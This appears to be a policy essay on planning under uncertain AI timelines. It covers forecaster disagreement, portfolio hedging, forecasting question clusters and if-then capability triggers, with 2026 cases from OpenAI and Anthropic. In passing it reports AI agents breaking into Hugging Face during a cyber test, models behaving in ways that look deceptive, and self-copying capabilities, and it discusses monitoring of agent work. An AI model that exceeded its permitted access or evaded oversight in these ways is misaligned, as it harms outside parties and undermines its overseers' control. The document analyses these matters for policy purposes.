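Forecasters' guesses about the risk from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the tournament lasted months and paid people for persuading others.

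A good track record wouldn't show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts less than 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. It would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably that the first was better, because errors on such small probabilities hardly affect the average score.

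This part of the argument is much weaker for timelines, where the disputed probabilities are rarely so small. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of AI milestones a 60% chance and another gives each 40%. If 60% is right and the milestones are independent, the first forecaster has a 95% chance of scoring better after about 65 milestones. Real milestones aren't independent, since one breakthrough can bring several forward, so more would be needed. But people could collect that many results within a few years.

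Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasting milestones is more workable and has a place in policy, but they worry about what the milestones mean. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure. But the question was about graduate exams, which they think are weak evidence of whether AI can replace workers. They are also sceptical of estimates based on the brain's computing power, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that just average researchers' answers. So they would accept some timeline forecasts, but not the ones officials are most likely to have heard of.

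Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess about extinction isn't one. Aryeh Englander replied that if the risk estimates are worthless, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would probably increase the risk, as they also claim. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

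The betting argument also applies here. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit and would prevent one in ten extinction-level disasters, each costing 1,000 units. It is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower. The government needs to know only whether the risk is above 1%, but the two medians from the tournament, 0.38% and 3%, are on opposite sides of that threshold.

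Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. This is a principle about government, so better forecasting couldn't refute it. Under this principle, the same forecast can be enough to justify one plan but not another. For example, a ministry might train inspectors because AI might take over AI research by 2028. This restricts nobody and wastes some money if the date is wrong. To justify halting AI development, the ministry would also need an estimate of the danger, which an accurate timeline doesn't provide.

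## How can forecasts and robust plans be combined?

Planners can use forecasts without relying on a single date for the arrival of transformative AI. They can divide their effort between preparing for early and late arrival, use short-range forecasts to see which scenario is coming true, or agree to act when AI reaches a certain ability, whatever the year. All of these approaches need some probabilities, but planners can use them without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive.

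### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally well-informed people with other dates are very unlikely to be right. When two such people disagree, he says, each should expect the other to have the better judgment about half the time. Experts also come from different fields, and no individual can judge all their evidence. For these reasons his own distribution, which has a median of 2038, is very wide.

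This argument is most convincing for people who haven't studied the question closely. A forecaster who finds an error in a colleague's model has good reason to give that colleague's date less weight. If all forecasters moved towards the average, their forecasts would also be less useful to readers, because each would partly repeat the others.

Ord expects many officials to misuse a wide range of possible dates. Some will pick the date they like best, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also think it might not. Others will wait until the timing is more certain, but it probably won't be until AI is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible.

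He recommends a portfolio, in which some people prepare for early arrival while others take on slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. If a project is worth V when it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, its expected value is

V × (1 − F)

where F is the chance that transformative AI arrives first. For Ord's five-year book, F is one in five, so it keeps 80% of its value.

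The 80% figure depends on Ord's distribution. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, which has a median of 2030, the book would lose more than half its value. The formula also counts a book's full value if it has its effect just before AI arrives, even though the book might otherwise have stayed useful for years. Ord's figures imply a 20% chance of arrival within five years and 50% within twelve. If the chance rises steadily in between, a book that does equal good in each of years six to ten keeps about 69% of its value.

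Slow projects can still be the right choice. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a third of its value and remain the best. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it in about half of cases.

The author accepts a one-in-five chance that his book will come too late and he will regret writing it. That feeling is different from regret in decision theory, which planners calculate for every future before they choose. Suppose the book does 10 units of good if it is in time and none if it isn't, while a quick report does 4 units either way. The book's largest regret is 4 and the report's is 6, so the book is the better choice under the minimax regret rule. It also has the higher expected value, 8 compared with 4. If AI then arrived in the fourth year, the author might feel terrible,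 but he would still have made a good choice. People may also feel worse about a wasted book than about one they never started, even though not writing the book has the larger regret in this example.

### The case for concentrating on early arrival

Some people accept a wide distribution but still think most effort should go into preparing for early dates. Few people work on AI safety now, so each of them adds more than someone who joins in ten years will. If AI comes soon, governments and companies will be least prepared, so good work could make more difference. It is also easier to plan for 2028 than for 2040, because the leading companies and the people in office will probably be much the same as today. Work aimed at an early date often remains useful if AI is late, but a training programme that produces its first graduates in 2035 can't help in 2028.

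Ord accepts part of this. He thinks neglect sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late, and he wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one. He also points out that slow projects can grow. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

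A simple model shows how much these arguments could change the division of effort. Let p be the chance that AI comes early, and let k be how many times as much good the same effort does if it is aimed at early arrival and AI does come early, compared with late work in a late future. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, the best share for early arrival is

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

| Chance of early arrival | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
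|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

If preparing for early arrival matters four times as much as preparing for late arrival, it should get half the effort even when early arrival has only a 20% chance. The other half should go to preparing for late arrival, because the first few people who do that achieve much more than the last few of a large group preparing for early arrival. The model assumes that each piece of work helps in only one future, so the early share should be higher if preparation for early arrival also helps when AI arrives late. Nobody has measured how much more the early preparation matters, and Ord and his critics could disagree about that even if they agreed on the chance of early arrival.

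These shares apply to everyone's combined effort. If 50% of that effort should go to preparing for early arrival and 70% already does, the next person should prepare for late arrival, even if they expect AI soon.

### Questions that show which future is approaching

The best division of effort changes as evidence comes in, but a scenario set in the 2030s gives planners few ways to update. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose attaching a cluster of short-range forecasting questions to each scenario. They think scenarios alone give officials a view that is too broad to act on, while a single forecast is too narrow. The questions have to be about the near future because even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events more than three to five years away.

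Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. To see whether "Triumphant China" is coming true, they suggest asking:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's international television network have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America?

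Every question has to pass the clairvoyance test. Someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

Intelligence agencies already watch for warning signs, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that precise forecasting questions work better than such signs because analysts who have imagined a future tend to see evidence for it everywhere. People are also bad at judging which events will matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that American diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting. Forecasts can also give a warning before anything happens. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China will take Taiwan from 10% to 20%, the US Navy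 can use that immediately.

With hindsight, their example also shows how hard it is to choose good questions. A question is most useful when its answer would be very different in different futures. Taiwan still held the island at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by only about 5% in 2023. Neither result is strong evidence about 2050, because growth above 10% was unlikely even for a China on its way to dominance.

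Other researchers have tried versions of the method. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wrote three five-year scenarios about US-China tensions and how the AI industry might fare. *Future Indices* describes how CSET linked the scenarios to near-term measurements, asked a crowd to forecast those measurements, and checked how far the forecasts departed from past trends. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman of RAND and Metaculus also feed the forecasts back into the scenarios. They choose questions by value of information, which favours those whose answers could affect a decision.

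### A question cluster for AI

Suppose the ministry wants to know whether AI will take over AI research before 2030. It could ask forecasters these questions, all with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The probabilities are invented, and show how likely a "yes" would be in each future:

| Question | AI takes over before 2030 | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Will METR publish a best estimate that AI has at least tripled the pace of progress at one company? | 60% | 10% |
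| Will OpenAI publish a real-world time horizon at least twice as long as in October 2026? | 50% | 30% |
| Will Anthropic report revenue above $30 billion for the first quarter of 2027? | 70% | 50% |

Let p be the chance of early arrival and q the forecasters' probability of "yes" to the METR question. Then

q = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

which gives p = (q − 0.1) / 0.5. If forecasters say 35%, the implied chance of early arrival is 50%. The range in which the ministry should hire technical staff, a p of about 47% to 60%, corresponds to a forecast between about 34% and 40% on the METR question. Below that range the ministry should fund the university department, and above it the emergency programme.

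The revenue question is easier to answer but much less useful, because the same range for p corresponds to forecasts between about 59% and 62%, and no forecaster can reliably distinguish those two probabilities.

The ministry still has to estimate how strongly each answer indicates early arrival. If the chance of a "yes" to the METR question in the late future is 20% instead of 10%, a forecast of 35% implies a p of only 37.5%, and the university department becomes the best choice. The forecasters no longer have to predict 2030, but someone still has to judge what a speed-up in 2027 implies about 2030. People who expect early arrival and those who expect late arrival disagree about this. They could help by agreeing in advance on which questions would separate their views.

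METR might also not get access to another company, or a company might redact the findings. The ministry would then learn little about AI from a "no", so it should word the question to exclude both cases.

### Acting on a capability instead of a date

Planners who disagree about when AI will reach a certain level of capability can still agree on what to do when it does. That level is a trigger, like the water level at which a riverside town starts building its flood barrier. Karnofsky helped develop the idea for AI in 2023 and explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay the model until it does.

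In his main example, X is the ability to act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The person being advised might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the trigger if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

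People who expect such a model soon would get safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away, or will never exist, would be agreeing to little more than regular tests. Karnofsky admits that triggers don't suit some dangers, such as harms that build up through many small incidents, and that people may choose the wrong capabilities to watch.

The leading AI companies have adopted policies of this kind. OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical", Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels", and Anthropic linked its capability thresholds to stricter safeguards.

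### What the companies did in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

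By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra was at the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it improved its safeguards. OpenAI planned to release Astra soon but to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

This is good evidence that a company can act on a trigger before it is certain, even when acting takes extra computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough. It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test.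 That pause was a response to an accident, so it is weaker evidence about whether triggers work.

Anthropic had moved in the other direction in February. Under its earlier policy, it had committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. But it promises to delay its most capable models only if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its competitors with similar models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

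Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone.

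Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would pause, partly because the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors didn't take similar precautions. They say the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could force a costly pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

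OpenAI's response took weeks, and the company could carry it out alone. Anthropic gave up a promise that might have stopped its work indefinitely while its rivals carried on. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that a company is more likely to act on a trigger if the response is within its power and the burden is manageable. Regulation could help by placing the same burden on competitors, and Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low.

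Companies can also change the triggers themselves. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, the things that someone in 2020 might have listed as reasons to pause, such as behaving in ways that look deceptive. In 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, at the level the company had first specified, didn't require its stricter safeguards. That may have been a sensible correction, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company changed a threshold because it was wrong or to avoid acting on it.

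### Why a trigger still needs a forecast

If safeguards take a year to build, a trigger that goes off when the danger arrives is a year too late. Karnofsky makes the same point in his account for the Carnegie Endowment, where he says a company has to estimate how many years away dangerous models are and hire enough people to be ready by then. He also recommends a buffer, so that the trigger goes off before the capability arrives but when it is already near.

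A forecast determines how large the buffer should be. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected, that buffer lasts about 17 months. At the 10.7-fold growth that Crox calculated from Epoch's data, it lasts nine months. A company that needed a year to prepare would have been ready in time under the first forecast but three months late under the second. Anthropic dropped the fixed number in 2024 because it thought the science of testing wasn't mature enough to set the buffer's size.

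OpenAI was able to finish Astra's safeguards within weeks, probably because it had been strengthening its protection against hacking since February, when it released its first model rated High. A government that has no inspectors when a trigger is met can't hire and train them in 25 days.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, calls the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, policymakers can act before the evidence is complete, or wait for evidence that often comes only after the technology is widely used. The safety report says progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and it doesn't recommend specific policies.

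BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards when tests couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. This standard is cautious and will cause false alarms. These are acceptable when a false alarm means a few weeks' delay and a missed danger could kill many people. They are much harder to accept when the response is an indefinite halt, so more disruptive responses need stronger evidence or a higher estimate of the danger.

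### What pays off whenever AI arrives

Planners can put off some of these judgements by starting with measures that help under both early and late dates. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements:

| Measure | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting AI models from theft | Useful if work starts now | Useful, with updates |
| Testing what AI can do | Useful | Useful, with new tests |
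| Technical staff in government | Some help | More help, if they stay |
| Rehearsed plans for AI accidents | Useful | Useful, if people keep rehearsing |
| Emergency programmes | Very useful | Mostly wasted |
| Deals tailored to today's companies and officials | Possibly very useful | Probably obsolete |
| New research fields and university departments | Little help | Possibly very useful |
| Limits on chip exports to China | May slow a rival | May have helped China build its own chip industry |

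Karnofsky makes the strongest case for protecting models from theft. It helps against many different dangers, so it would probably also help against dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It takes a long time to do well, which is a reason to start before any trigger is reached.

Some measures, such as limits on chip exports, could do harm if AI arrives late, rather than just become less useful. Ord warns that by 2035 the limits may have given China 13 years to develop its own chips. A government might be more willing to accept that risk if it expects AI in 2028 than if it expects it in 2040.

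A ministry also should not spend its whole budget on measures that help in every future. Its technical staff are useful in all of them but are not the best choice in any one. Once the ministry has enough staff to run tests and respond to a trigger, it needs to estimate how likely each future is to decide how to divide the remaining money between the emergency programme and the university department.
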